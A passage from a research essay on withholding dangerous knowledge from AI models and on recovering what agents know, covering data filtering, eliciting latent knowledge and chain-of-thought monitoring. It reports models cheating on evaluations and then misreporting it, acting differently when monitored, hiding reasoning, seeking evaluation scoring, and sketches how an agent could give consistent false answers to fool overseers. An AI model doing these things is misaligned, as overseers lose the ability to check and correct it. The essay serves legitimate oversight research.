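| Subject | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 1.27 | 4.09 |
| Biology | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Other subjects | 0.03 | 0.16 |

Performance falls in biology because it overlaps with medicine, but hardly changes in the other subjects. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, found the same overlap in a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Removing the biology articles made the model worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Also removing the articles on those three subjects made it even worse at biology.

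Shilov and colleagues got a better trade-off by changing where the model stored its knowledge. During training, they let articles labelled as biology alter only a small reserved part of the network, then deleted that part afterwards. The model lost more knowledge of biology than with either kind of filtering, and kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than with the stricter filter. The method made training on general knowledge about 6% less efficient. A developer could also keep a copy of the model from before the deletion for trusted users, such as medical researchers.

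Facts about a subject also turn up in documents about other things. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from phrases quoted in English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, then predicted medical text no better than a model trained on unfiltered text using one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had the same effect as cutting computing power only about thirtyfold. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, and one wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". They scored slightly worse than usual on biology and no worse on other subjects.

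### Missing knowledge and suppressed knowledge

A model that fails an exam may still have the knowledge, because developers can also train it to suppress what it has learned. Further training helps distinguish suppressed knowledge from missing knowledge. Marosi and Antal (2026) studied this in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, using small models that predict chess moves. In chess, a player whose king is under attack, or "in check", must deal with the attack at once. The researchers never trained some models to respond to check, and trained others to respond and then to forget how. When they resumed training on all the positions without check, one kind of model that had forgotten the skill regained most of it within 12 training steps, while the models that had never learned it barely changed.

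Language models can also reveal facts that seem to have been removed. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested models whose developers had tried to remove particular facts after training. It reports that the models often revealed these facts when a question required several steps of reasoning, and that some facts were easier to recover this way than with a direct question.

Filtered models resist retraining better, but how much better depends on the subject and the measure. Those trained by O'Brien and colleagues withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of hazardous biology, more than ten times as much as models protected only after training. Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Suppression raised this to 2.1 million tokens,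 still only about 0.01% of the original training text. Some of the quick recovery may come from learning how medical papers are written rather than from learning medicine.

Marosi and Antal measured a skill more directly. They removed about 97% of the text on Rust, a programming language, from the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model. The filtered model predicted Rust terms correctly 52% of the time, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. After they restored the Rust text, the filtered model closed half of the gap with 2.1% of the training the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy.

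Learning a missing subject also takes less training as a model learns more about everything else. In another experiment, Marosi and Antal left the names of capital cities in the training text but at first did not train the model to predict them. They then started that training at various points. At the latest point, the model needed less than 2% as much training as a new model to learn the capitals. It needed 12 times as much training to learn a scrambled list that matched countries with the wrong capitals as it did to learn the true list, although the two were about equally hard for a new model. The model had evidently learned a good deal from the rest of the text about which city belongs to which country.

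Larger models make filtering more effective in one respect but easier to undo in another. Rathi and Radford found that filtering left larger models further behind unfiltered models of the same size on medicine, but that larger models needed proportionately less retraining to catch up. An attacker would still need data for the retraining, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good data may be the main obstacle, since the harmless substitute they used for dangerous data, together with its related tests, had cost over $200,000 to produce.

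### What a model can work out from the rest

Marosi and Antal also trained chess models only on games in which nobody was ever in check. At the first check in a new game, these models ranked the move actually played first among the legal replies 65% to 68% of the time, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained normally.

Models trained without checks were less reliable than normally trained models about which moves were legal. The researchers tested this with pairs of positions and the same two moves, where the move that was legal in one position was illegal in the other, and vice versa. The largest model trained without checks preferred the legal move in both positions 78% of the time, compared with at least 93% for models trained normally.

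The models could infer part of the rule because players who are not in check also avoid exposing their king. When the researchers stopped training a model on positions where this mattered, other positions contributed 63% less to its skill at handling check. Removing positions at random reduced this contribution by 19% to 33%. To keep a model ignorant of a fact, a developer may therefore have to remove related facts that are harmless in themselves.

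An arbitrary convention is much harder to infer. In one written notation for molecules, a digit marks the place where a ring of atoms closes. A model that was never trained to predict these digits, although they appeared in its training text as input, gave the correct one a probability of 0.0004. Two steps of retraining raised the probability to 0.36. Dangerous know-how probably includes facts of both sorts. General chemistry may narrow down which reactions could work, but somebody usually has to find the right quantities and conditions by experiment.

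In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can infer a fact from many indirect hints when no training document states it. They trained GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about the distance between "City 50337" and known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away. When asked, the model could identify the city as Paris. Across five such cities, it named the right one 56% of the time. It could also often pick out a typical local food, although none of these documents mentioned food.

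In another task, the researchers trained models on the results of individual coin flips. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. By comparing the probabilities that the models gave for each bias, the researchers correctly identified the coin for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all 8 versions of GPT-4. Learning a coin's bias this way is much like learning a transition probability, because the model had to infer it from many outcomes without being told the answer.

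The Paris result is less like discovering a recipe, because the model already knew about Paris and only had to connect it with a label. It also had about 5,000 training examples pointing to each city. Evidence for a dangerous fact would probably be sparser and mixed with much more unrelated text. Treutlein and colleagues thought 2024 models were unlikely to make the more complex inferences that matter for safety, though GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

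Later work suggests that some of these inferences are fairly shallow. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) found that adding one fixed adjustment to a model's internal activity could often reproduce them. Such an adjustment could push a model towards a concept it has already learned, but seems less likely to supply a new one. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models and found that the same tendency to associate facts produced both correct and false inferences. If a model inferred a dangerous recipe this way, its user might have to test many wrong versions to find the right one.

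### Does better reasoning make rediscovery likelier?

Treutlein and colleagues did not let their models reason step by step before answering. The leading models of 2026 can reason at length and carry out experiments, so they could probably work out more than the earlier results suggest.

It is hard to measure how much more they could work out, because strong models have usually been trained on the answers already. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that rediscovering a known law proves little if the law may have been in the training data.

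*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows that such tests can mislead. The researchers gave a 20-billion-parameter model pairs of competing explanations, such as Einstein's account of moving bodies and Lorentz's older theory of the aether, and tested whether it could identify which one reinterpreted the evidence. It was right 87% of the time when the names were included and 48% of the time when the researchers disguised them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The higher score seems to reflect memorized knowledge of who turned out to be right. The test had only five cases, and the model was much weaker than the best available, so the result is little evidence of how well the best models reason.

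Telling a model to ignore a fact is not a good substitute for the model not knowing it. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a modern model to answer as if it were in an earlier year does not reliably remove its later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly related to the question.

Some researchers have instead trained models entirely on old text. *Introducing talkie* (2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested several such models on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and found that they became worse at predicting text about events from around the date their training text ended. The method therefore seems to produce real ignorance, although modern text can slip in, such as through a later edition of an old book.

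These models allow a fairer test of rediscovery. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it can arrive at general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) notes that a project called Machina Mirabilis has attempted something similar. But the models that truly lack later knowledge are much weaker than the leading ones. When talkie's developers announced it, they were still training a model at the level of GPT-3, which dates from 2020. If such a model failed to discover general relativity, a stronger one might still succeed.

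Researchers can also test strong models on facts that nobody has written down. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) describes a test in which models investigated worlds with altered physical laws. To succeed, a model had to describe each altered law correctly, including when it applied, and support its claims with experiments. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 16.7% of the time, and ten other models never did. Claude Opus 5 also described the laws correctly 16.7% of the time, but its experiments did not justify its claims. For a dangerous fact, a correct description might be enough, since a correct recipe works even if its discoverer can't prove it.

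So the best models can sometimes discover facts that were never in their training data, at least when they can experiment. None of these studies removed a dangerous subject from a leading model and then asked the model to work it out again. Better reasoning should help most with facts that follow from what a model still knows, such as the legal replies to check in chess. It should help much less with quantities that somebody has to measure, unless the agent can use a laboratory or an accurate simulation.

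### Facts that an agent can look up

An agent that cannot work out a fact may still find it in a document. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 questions about hazardous biology. With each question, they gave their models the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. The filtered models did well, even though they had never learned the facts in training. In the theorem, a policy takes the history so far as input, as well as the goal, so the knowledge of an agent with access to documents includes whatever it has just read.

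The researchers could largely prevent this with a technique that disrupts how a model processes dangerous material, even when the model is given that material directly. But none of the defences they tested stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the documents. They also point out that if a dangerous fact is easy to find, a person could find it without the model. A company that keeps control of its model could even use this weakness, by filtering dangerous facts out of the training text and giving only trusted users access to a database of them.

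Agents may also seek out withheld facts while they are running. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by the evaluator METR, examined agents that had tried to learn how an evaluation was scored. ARIA (2026), the agency behind Safeguarded AI, saw a milder case in its own tests, in which agents had to discover the hidden rules of simulated worlds. When old logs were visible, some agents tried to read about earlier attempts instead of working out the rules themselves.

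### Weapons, tests and overseers

As expected, knowledge of how to make a weapon seems to be the easiest of the three kinds of dangerous fact to withhold. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works well on scientific facts because they are precise and come from a small share of documents. It works less well on tendencies that do not require exact knowledge, such as using abusive language.

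A model that lacks dangerous knowledge can still be trained to refuse dangerous questions, because it can detect that they are unfamiliar without understanding them. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained without medical words refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions.

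Facts about testing are much harder to withhold, because the most important one, whether the agent is being tested now, is not in the training text. A developer could remove every document about AI evaluations, and a model trained only on text from before 1931 would presumably not know what an AI evaluation is. But an agent may still be able to tell from what it observes that it is being tested, just as the filtered models could read an answer in a document they were given. To withhold that fact, developers have to make tests look like real use.

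A model might also learn about its situation from its training even if no document describes it. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites evidence that language models can describe behaviour they are being trained to show, even if nobody has described it to them. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* warns that a model might combine seemingly unimportant details from its training to conclude that it was being evaluated. A filter that removed only documents about testing would not prevent this.

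Knowledge of overseers is even harder to remove, because nearly everything people write contains some information about how people think. Text from before 1931 contains nothing about modern AI companies, but its novels, newspapers and court cases are full of people judging, bargaining and lying. A developer could train a system only on science and mathematics, as in the STEM AI proposal, but the system would be much less useful for work that involves people.

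Even that would not be enough if people then trained the system by approving or rejecting its work. Each decision is evidence about what they approve of, just as each coin flip was evidence about the coin. The developer cannot withhold these decisions, because the system is learning from them, even if the developer leaves out the overseers' names and everything written about them.

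## Can extraction tell overseers what they do not already know?

If developers cannot keep a capable agent ignorant, they might at least find out what it knows. A recovered world model would be most useful where the agent knows something that its overseers do not know and cannot check, but that is also where it is hardest to tell whether the recovered model is right.

### The diamond in the vault

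Christiano, Cotra and Xu described this difficulty in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Their main example is a vault that holds a diamond. Cameras film the vault, and an AI system predicts what they will show after a given series of actions by the vault's defences. The owners then choose a series for which the predicted video shows the diamond still in place.

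Some of those actions might let a thief take the diamond and leave a fake, or put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would look the same. But to predict it correctly, the system may have had to infer that the thief would come and what the thief would do. This knowledge is latent, meaning that the system has it but the video does not show it. The owners want to ask whether the diamond is really there and get an answer based on all of the system's knowledge.

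The owners could train a "reporter", a part of the system that answers questions, by rewarding it whenever it agreed with people who had examined the video. But a reporter that passes on the information the system has would do no better than one that predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers would be the same until a thief fooled the camera, which is when the owners most need accurate answers.

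ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* limits the problem to straightforward questions whose answers are unambiguous and known to the system. Even so, for every training method it had thought of, ARC could describe a case in which the system would answer badly even though it knew the answer. ARC did not claim that such cases would arise in practice.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem mathematically. Everitt and Richens worked on both this paper and the necessity theorem. The paper distinguishes a truthful answer, which is correct, from an honest one, which gives the agent's best guess. A football referee who relies on linesmen and repeats one of their rare mistakes is honest but not truthful. So is a referee who wrongly believes the linesmen were bribed and so ignores their correct report. Solving the problem requires a way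 to train a capable agent to be honest even about things its developers cannot observe.

The paper proves two results about training an agent by judging its answers. If the judge makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent will learn to give the judge's beliefs instead of its own. If the judge makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce such an agent, unless something in the training favours honest agents over others that perform equally well. For example, suppose programmers correctly label thousands of simple pieces of code as working or faulty. An agent trained on these labels could learn to find faults or to find the faults that programmers notice, and nobody could tell which from its performance on the simple code.

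Richens and colleagues cite the 2021 report when they explain why an agent that knows more than its supervisor is hard to audit, and they present extraction as pointing towards a solution.

### A choice instead of a question

The extraction procedure has an important advantage over a reporter because it does not require asking the agent what it believes. An agent that tries to achieve whatever goal it is given has a reason to choose the more likely alternative, and its choice reveals its estimate. The impossibility results concern agents trained to answer questions, so they do not apply directly.

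Economists use similar devices. In a Vickrey auction, the bidder with the highest sealed bid wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidders therefore do best to bid what the object is worth to them, and the auctioneer learns this without relying on their honesty. Friedl and colleagues point out that such a device works only if the auctioneer hands over the object. A full solution would let people simply ask the agent, but overseers worried about one particular danger might be content with a device.

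Suppose that locking the vault's inner door keeps the diamond safe for a night with probability 0.7. Thieves take it on the other 30% of nights, and in five thefts out of six they leave a glass copy. The camera therefore shows what looks like the diamond on 95% of mornings. Suppose also that the police always recover the diamond, since the theorem does not cover irreversible losses. With ten attempts per test, an optimal agent that bets on the diamond would switch at 7, giving an estimate of 0.7, while one that bets on the picture would switch at 10, giving an estimate of 1. The owners would learn of a serious danger from the first estimate, but the second would reassure them.

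### Goals about the diamond and goals about the picture

The estimate the owners get depends on what the agent takes its goals to be about. Cifuentes's version of the theorem for partly hidden environments uses goals about true states, such as the diamond being in the vault. An agent can therefore achieve a goal without knowing it has. For example, it might protect the diamond very well but be unable to tell the diamond from a glass copy.

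Goals about observations need not reveal the underlying world, and Cifuentes leaves open which transition probabilities an outsider could still recover from them. For the vault's owners, such goals would reveal only how likely the picture is to look right, which they could already learn from a system they had.

The owners therefore need an agent that pursues goals about the diamond itself, but they can train it only with the evidence they have. Suppose they reward it whenever the camera shows the diamond. If thieves leave glass copies during training, the owners will sometimes reward the agent when the diamond has been stolen, and an agent that learns to keep the picture looking right will receive more reward than one that protects the diamond. If no thief does this during training, the two agents will receive the same reward. Friedl and colleagues prove that training may then produce an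 agent with the wrong goal, even if that goal leads to very bad results in other situations.

An agent that had learned to care about the picture would switch at 10 when the owners asked about the diamond. The owners would have recorded a fact about the picture as a fact about the diamond, without the agent trying to deceive them.

This is not a counterexample to the theorem, because the agent is not competent at goals about the diamond. But to confirm that an agent was competent at those goals, the owners would have to find out how often the diamond really survived the night, and then they would not need to extract the answer. (The method of Lu and colleagues has a similar limitation, since it needs the true probability as an input.)

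The owners could instead test the agent on many things they can check, such as doors, alarms and objects they can weigh. If it took goals about all of these literally, that would be some evidence that it took goals about the diamond literally too. It would not be proof, because a reporter could answer every checkable question correctly and still get the rest wrong.

### The overseers supply the categories

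Because the overseers supply the ontology, it may lack something important that the agent's own model includes. Friedl and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that the developers and the agent use the same list of variables. They note that without this assumption, even defining an honest answer is hard, because a question may refer to something absent from the agent's model.

One of their examples of a hidden fact is the planet Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. Suppose an AI had inferred this before anyone else suspected that there was another planet. Astronomers who extracted its world model could have asked only about the planets they knew, and they would have received excellent predictions of where Uranus would be but no mention of Neptune.

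They would still have learned where their theory failed, because the predictions would have differed from their own. Overseers can therefore learn from extraction that a familiar action has an unexpected result, though they may have to find the reason themselves. An estimate of 0.7 for the diamond would be useful to owners who expected 0.95, even if they had never thought of glass copies.

Poor categories can also make the estimate wrong. Suppose the diamond survives an attempt with probability 0.95 when the guard is awake and 0.45 when the guard is asleep. The guard is equally likely to be awake for all ten attempts or asleep for all ten, and the agent cannot tell which in advance. Overseers who do not know about the guard assume one fixed probability of survival. The diamond survives 70% of attempts on average, but an optimal agent would switch at 8, so the overseers would estimate 0.8.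 This matches neither the average nor the probability on either kind of night. The agent's answers would match those of an optimal agent in a vault where the probability was 0.8.

This happens because the vault is not a Markov process in the overseers' categories. The chance of a theft depends on something they left out, so the attempts are not independent. The bound on the error therefore no longer holds, and the overseers cannot tell this from the test.

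ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a different approach that does not require anyone to name the hidden fact. Overseers would look for cases where the system predicts a normal picture but reaches that prediction in an unusual way. They might then learn that something was wrong with the vault before they knew what it was, but they would need access to the system's internals.

### Whether the agent answers as it would act

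The procedure uses only the agent's first action. If the agent can tell that a goal is only a query, it may act differently than it would in a real task, and the guarantee does not cover that case.

Suppose an agent knows that the diamond survives 70% of nights but wants the owners to think that the vault is safe. It could choose as if the probability were 0.95. When r is 9, it would then bet that the diamond survives all ten nights rather than at most nine. That bet would fail about 97% of the time, far more often than any competent agent would fail on such an easy choice. But nobody would see the agent fail, because nobody would make it carry out the goal.

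The owners could make the agent carry out some of the goals and check the results. This would discourage false answers if the agent wanted to succeed and could not predict which goals they would check. An agent that could predict the checks could choose honestly on those goals and dishonestly on the rest. The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) says the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that models sometimes perform differently depending on whether they are monitored.

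The owners could also test for consistency by asking about the same probability in different ways: with counts of successes, with runs of successes and failures, and with bets against a door whose odds they know. An agent that made up its answers one at a time would probably contradict itself. But an agent could avoid contradictions by imagining a safer vault and answering every query as if that vault were real, and a capable planner might find this easy.

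An agent could also give misleading answers without trying to deceive. The theorem assumes that the agent is competent at the strange goals used in the proof, which may not follow from competence at ordinary work. An agent that is good at protecting vaults, for example, may never have had to choose between "at most seven successes" and "more than seven".

### The number of questions

With 50 attempts per test, trying each value of r in turn takes up to 50 questions for each transition. Recovering all 2,000 transitions of the 20-state environment could therefore take 100,000 questions, or about 12,000 with the halving search. The table shows how these numbers grow with the number of states when the number of actions stays at five.

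| Environment | Possible transitions | Questions, trying every r | Questions, halving the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 states | 2,000 | 100,000 | 12,000 |
| 625 states | 2 million | 98 million | 12 million |
| 30 yes-or-no facts | 5.8 × 10¹⁸ | 2.9 × 10²⁰ | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ |

The last row describes a world with only 30 true-or-false facts, which is enough for about a billion states, and any real building has far more such facts. Asking all these questions would still give only moderate accuracy, since even for a perfect agent the original bound at this depth allows an error of 0.07 when the probability is one half.

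Overseers rarely need the whole model, though. If the vault's owners are worried about one transition, roughly six questions are enough. They can also skip transitions they know are impossible, such as pushing a door and arriving three floors up.

To choose a few questions, overseers must know roughly where the danger lies. They must also group states. "The diamond is in the vault" covers a vast number of complete states of the building, which differ in where the guard is, what the weather is like and who has a key. Grouping them makes the number of questions manageable, but it risks the kind of error that the sleeping guard caused. The number of questions is therefore a less basic obstacle than ontology, because overseers with the right categories could ask far fewer.

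### The world as it is and as the agent sees it

Richens and colleagues aimed to recover how the environment works, not what the agent believes about it. A competent agent's choices have to suit the actual environment, so an estimate drawn from those choices must be close to the truth, whatever is happening inside the agent.

The variant that recovers the agent's own model, including its mistakes, comes closer to eliciting beliefs. It measures success by that model instead of by what really happens. For every goal up to depth n,

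chance of success according to the agent's model ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance according to that model.

The rest of the proof is unchanged, including the error bound. The failure rate δ measures how well the agent's choices fit its beliefs, so the proof allows for an agent that plans imperfectly and is badly mistaken about the world.

Older results in decision theory also infer beliefs from choices. The best known, by the statistician Leonard Savage, requires the agent to rank all its possible actions and obey strict rules of rationality, whereas the variant needs only the agent's top choice. Richens and colleagues add that results like Savage's can fit a world model even to an agent that acts at random, so they do not show that the agent has learned anything. But the variant assumes that the agent has a world model, which the sceptics dispute and the original theorem did not need to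 assume.

Overseers would ask the same questions and get the same number whether they assumed that the agent is competent or that its choices fit its beliefs. If the number is 0.7, the first assumption implies that the diamond survives about 70% of nights, while the second implies only that the agent believes it does. Overseers who could not check the diamond would have to decide which assumption was safer. The difference should matter less as agents improve. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful.

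A recovered probability can be more useful than an honest answer, if an honest answer is defined as one that names whatever the agent thinks most likely. An agent that gave the diamond a 70% chance of surviving the night could honestly answer "yes" when the owners asked whether it would survive, but the owners would also want to know about the 30% risk of losing it.

However, the owners in the original example wanted to know where the diamond is now, and they could not learn that from transition probabilities. The owners could not tell from the vault's general record of thefts whether last night's video was genuine. Overseers could extend the procedure by giving the agent a goal about the present, such as pulling the left lever if the diamond is in the vault and the right lever if it is not. An optimal agent would pull the left lever if everything it had observed made the diamond more likely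 to be there than not. A single choice like this would not recover a world model, and the agent would still have to understand that the goal was about the diamond and not the video image.

### Reading activations

Overseers with access to an agent's network could use a probe to read its activations, the numbers the network computes as it works. Richens and colleagues point out that researchers have to fit a probe to one agent in one environment, and may have to retrain it if either changes. Extraction needs neither this fitting nor labelled examples.

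Extraction has an advantage in the vault because it does not require researchers to label examples. To train a probe that detects whether the system expects the diamond to be there, researchers need examples in which they know the answer. The easiest cases to label are those where nobody has fooled the camera, and in those cases a probe for the diamond would give the same results as a probe for the camera's picture. But extraction still depends on labels indirectly, because the agent had to learn what "the diamond" means from examples that people could judge.

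Extraction can also tolerate some failures by the agent, as the 20-state experiment showed. This is less reassuring if the agent is hiding something, because its failures would then be concentrated on the questions that matter most.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) compared ways of uncovering hidden knowledge. They trained language models to use a fact but deny knowing it. One model gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever writing it. Another followed an encoded instruction that it would not reveal. A third gave advice suited to a user of a particular gender but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. A smaller language model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess the secret.

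In the most effective methods, the researchers either wrote the beginning of a model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it, or had the model write the user's next message. Neither method involved looking inside the model. With these methods, the auditor identified the hidden instruction or the user's gender more than 90% of the time. The methods worked less well for the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that word, but asking for it in another language helped.

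Reading activations usually helped the auditor too, but by less. A model can refuse a direct request for a secret without retrieving the secret, and its activations may then contain no sign of it. The readings could also be ambiguous. For example, one method sometimes picked out words for both genders.

The study also contains a close parallel to extraction. To check that the third model had learned the user's gender, the researchers gave it questions with two possible answers, where the better answer depended on the gender. It did about as well as a model that had been told the gender, so its choices revealed the gender even though it denied knowing it.

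But the researchers knew which fact to test for and told the auditor what kind of secret to look for. For gender, the auditor had only two options. Overseers who did not know that an agent was hiding anything would have a much harder task.

Some newer tools need less guidance. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *AuditBench* (2026), a test of auditing methods on models with hidden behaviours, an auditor can have an oracle describe the activations at each point in a text. The oracle answers the same standard question five times to produce a range of descriptions. These could reveal something that the auditor had not thought to ask about, which the extraction procedure cannot do.

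Oracles have weaknesses of their own. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that further training on the activations of a model with a secret can make an oracle unable to detect the concept it is supposed to reveal. It is also hard to know when to trust an oracle. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) uses 20 models, each with a different secret word, so the researchers can mark every answer right or wrong, but overseers of a real agent would not have the answers to check against.

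### Asking the agent and reading its reasoning

Overseers can also ask the model directly. AISI tested five leading models for cheating, which includes breaking a task's rules to reach the goal, and all five cheated. When the testers asked about it, the models identified what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). AISI does not think the models were trying to deceive anyone, but their answers were still unreliable, even about something they had just done.

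Many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act, and overseers can learn things from it that they would not have thought to ask about. But AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Some are weakening faster than AISI expected, according to the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

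One reason is that models need to write less down. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems earlier models had solved this way would take about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when told to, though this is hard for them to keep up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and gave no figures for how often models do it in ordinary use.

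OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion. Models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models can give a model more control over what its written reasoning shows. Neither ability perfectly measures how easy a model is to monitor, but the researchers expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models become more intelligent.

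If written reasoning becomes less informative, overseers will have to rely more on other evidence. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues examine five sources of evidence: a model's behaviour, its written reasoning, its internals, the design of its memory, and training for honesty. Extraction uses only behaviour, so it would still work on an agent that wrote nothing down.

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction procedure on agents whose only outputs were moves in a 20-state environment. A language-model agent would receive the either-or goal in words, and its opening action might be a few words in reply. If it did not expect to carry out its choice, it might treat the goal as an exam question about probability, or give whatever answer it thought its overseers wanted. Extraction would then differ little from asking the model what it believed.

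## Would a recovered world model predict what the agent will do?

Suppose extraction works, and overseers have an accurate model of how an agent's actions change its environment. They could use it to check a plan the agent proposes or to predict what the agent will do, but these two uses require different information.

For example, a hospital's delivery robot could go through a ward, with a 2% chance of bumping into a patient, or through the basement, which is slower but has a 0.1% chance. If the robot proposes the ward, its overseers can get the risk from the recovered world model and reject the plan. They need the transition probabilities and a definition of harm, but they don't need to know why the robot preferred the ward. To predict which route it would take if nobody checked, they would also need to know how it weighs speed against patient safety and what it believes about the ward.

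*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) makes the same point with a drone that could deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. A drone with a harmless goal can still cause harm if its map is wrong. If the map mislabels a highway as the delivery address, the drone will deliver the pizza there, into traffic.

### Checking a plan

A plan check covers only the transitions that the plan might involve, which helps overseers who have an incomplete world model. Lu and colleagues note that web tasks often depend on a few critical steps, such as logging in or submitting a form.

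However, a model can be good enough for a task but not for safety. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that two histories can lead to the same predicted reward but differ in something that matters for choosing a safe action. A model of delivery times might treat two corridors as identical even though one is full of patients on crutches.

The check also assumes that the environment still works as it did when overseers recovered the model. In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026), a planner represents each possible change as an alteration to one part of a causal model, and tracks how likely each change is as well as the current state. Overseers could check plans in the same way, but they would need to know what causes what, which they may not be able to learn from transition probabilities.

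Finally, overseers can check only the plans they see. If the agent might depart from its plan, they have to predict its behaviour.

### Separating goals from beliefs

Levine notes that nobody can recover both an agent's goals and its world model from its behaviour without further assumptions, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of the two. A robot that always takes the stairs might want to be quick and believe the lift is broken, or it might know the lift works and want to avoid people.

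The extraction procedure gets around this by giving the agent a goal and assuming that the agent tries to achieve it. Overseers could then combine the recovered model with the agent's behaviour in ordinary work to infer what goal it pursues when nobody gives it one. This is inverse reinforcement learning, and Richens and colleagues note that it can fully determine an agent's goal only if the agent's behaviour is observed in several environments. For example, a robot that passes its charger on every trip might have the goal of being near the charger or might just be taking the shortest route, and overseers could find out which by moving the charger.

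Overseers may not need to determine the goal completely. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that if the environments differ enough in how actions change their states, the inferred goal will still carry over to new ones.

### Predicting an agent after a change

Even if overseers know an agent's goal, they may not know what it believes about an unfamiliar situation. Alexis Bellot, Richens and Everitt, who also helped prove the necessity theorem, studied this problem in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that observers know what the agent is trying to maximise and have unlimited data on its decisions and their results in one environment, then ask what the observers can conclude about its decisions after the environment changes.

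Bellot and colleagues' agent behaves as if a structural causal model guided it. In such a model, a rule determines each variable from other variables and from hidden random factors. To work out the effect of intervening on a variable, the agent replaces that variable's rule and leaves the others unchanged. Bellot and colleagues claim only that the model accounts for the agent's behaviour, not that the agent literally contains it.

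They also assume "grounding", which means the agent's beliefs about the results of every possible decision are correct in the training environment. This is a strong assumption because it includes decisions the agent seldom makes. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes how an agent can settle into a steady state, in which the action it thinks best produces only results that its beliefs can explain. For example, a robot that wrongly believed the lift was broken could take the stairs forever without finding out. Grounding is more plausible if the agent tried all its options during training.

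#### The medical example

Suppose a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B, and tries to help as many patients as possible. The patients fall into five equally common types, which differ in hidden ways such as fitness. Doctors then start using the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which keeps their blood pressure high. The table shows which treatments normally help each type, and what two possible internal models predict for patients on the second drug.

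| Patient type | Normal blood pressure level | Helped by, normally | Helped by, on second drug (model 1) | Helped by, on second drug (model 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | B | B | B |
| 2 | Low | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | Low | A | B | A |
| 4 | High | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Low | Neither | B | A |
| **Share helped** | | **A 40%, B 60%** | **A 20%, B 80%** | **A 80%, B 40%** |

The two models agree about everything that happened in training. But an AI with model 1 would give B to patients on the second drug, while an AI with model 2 would give them A. More data from the original patients could never show which model the AI has.

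The original data narrow the possibilities by showing how the treatments work for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already high. B helps both types and A helps only type 4, so these patients give B an advantage of 0.2. The other 60% of patients never had high blood pressure in training, so the AI could believe anything about how they would respond. Those beliefs could raise or lower B's advantage by up to 0.6.

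B's total advantage in the AI's model, which Bellot and colleagues call the preference gap, could therefore be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. A's advantage over B could be as low as −0.8. Observers can rule out a treatment only if the lower bound on the other's advantage is above zero. Both lower bounds are negative here, so observers can't rule out either treatment.

#### When observers can rule out a decision

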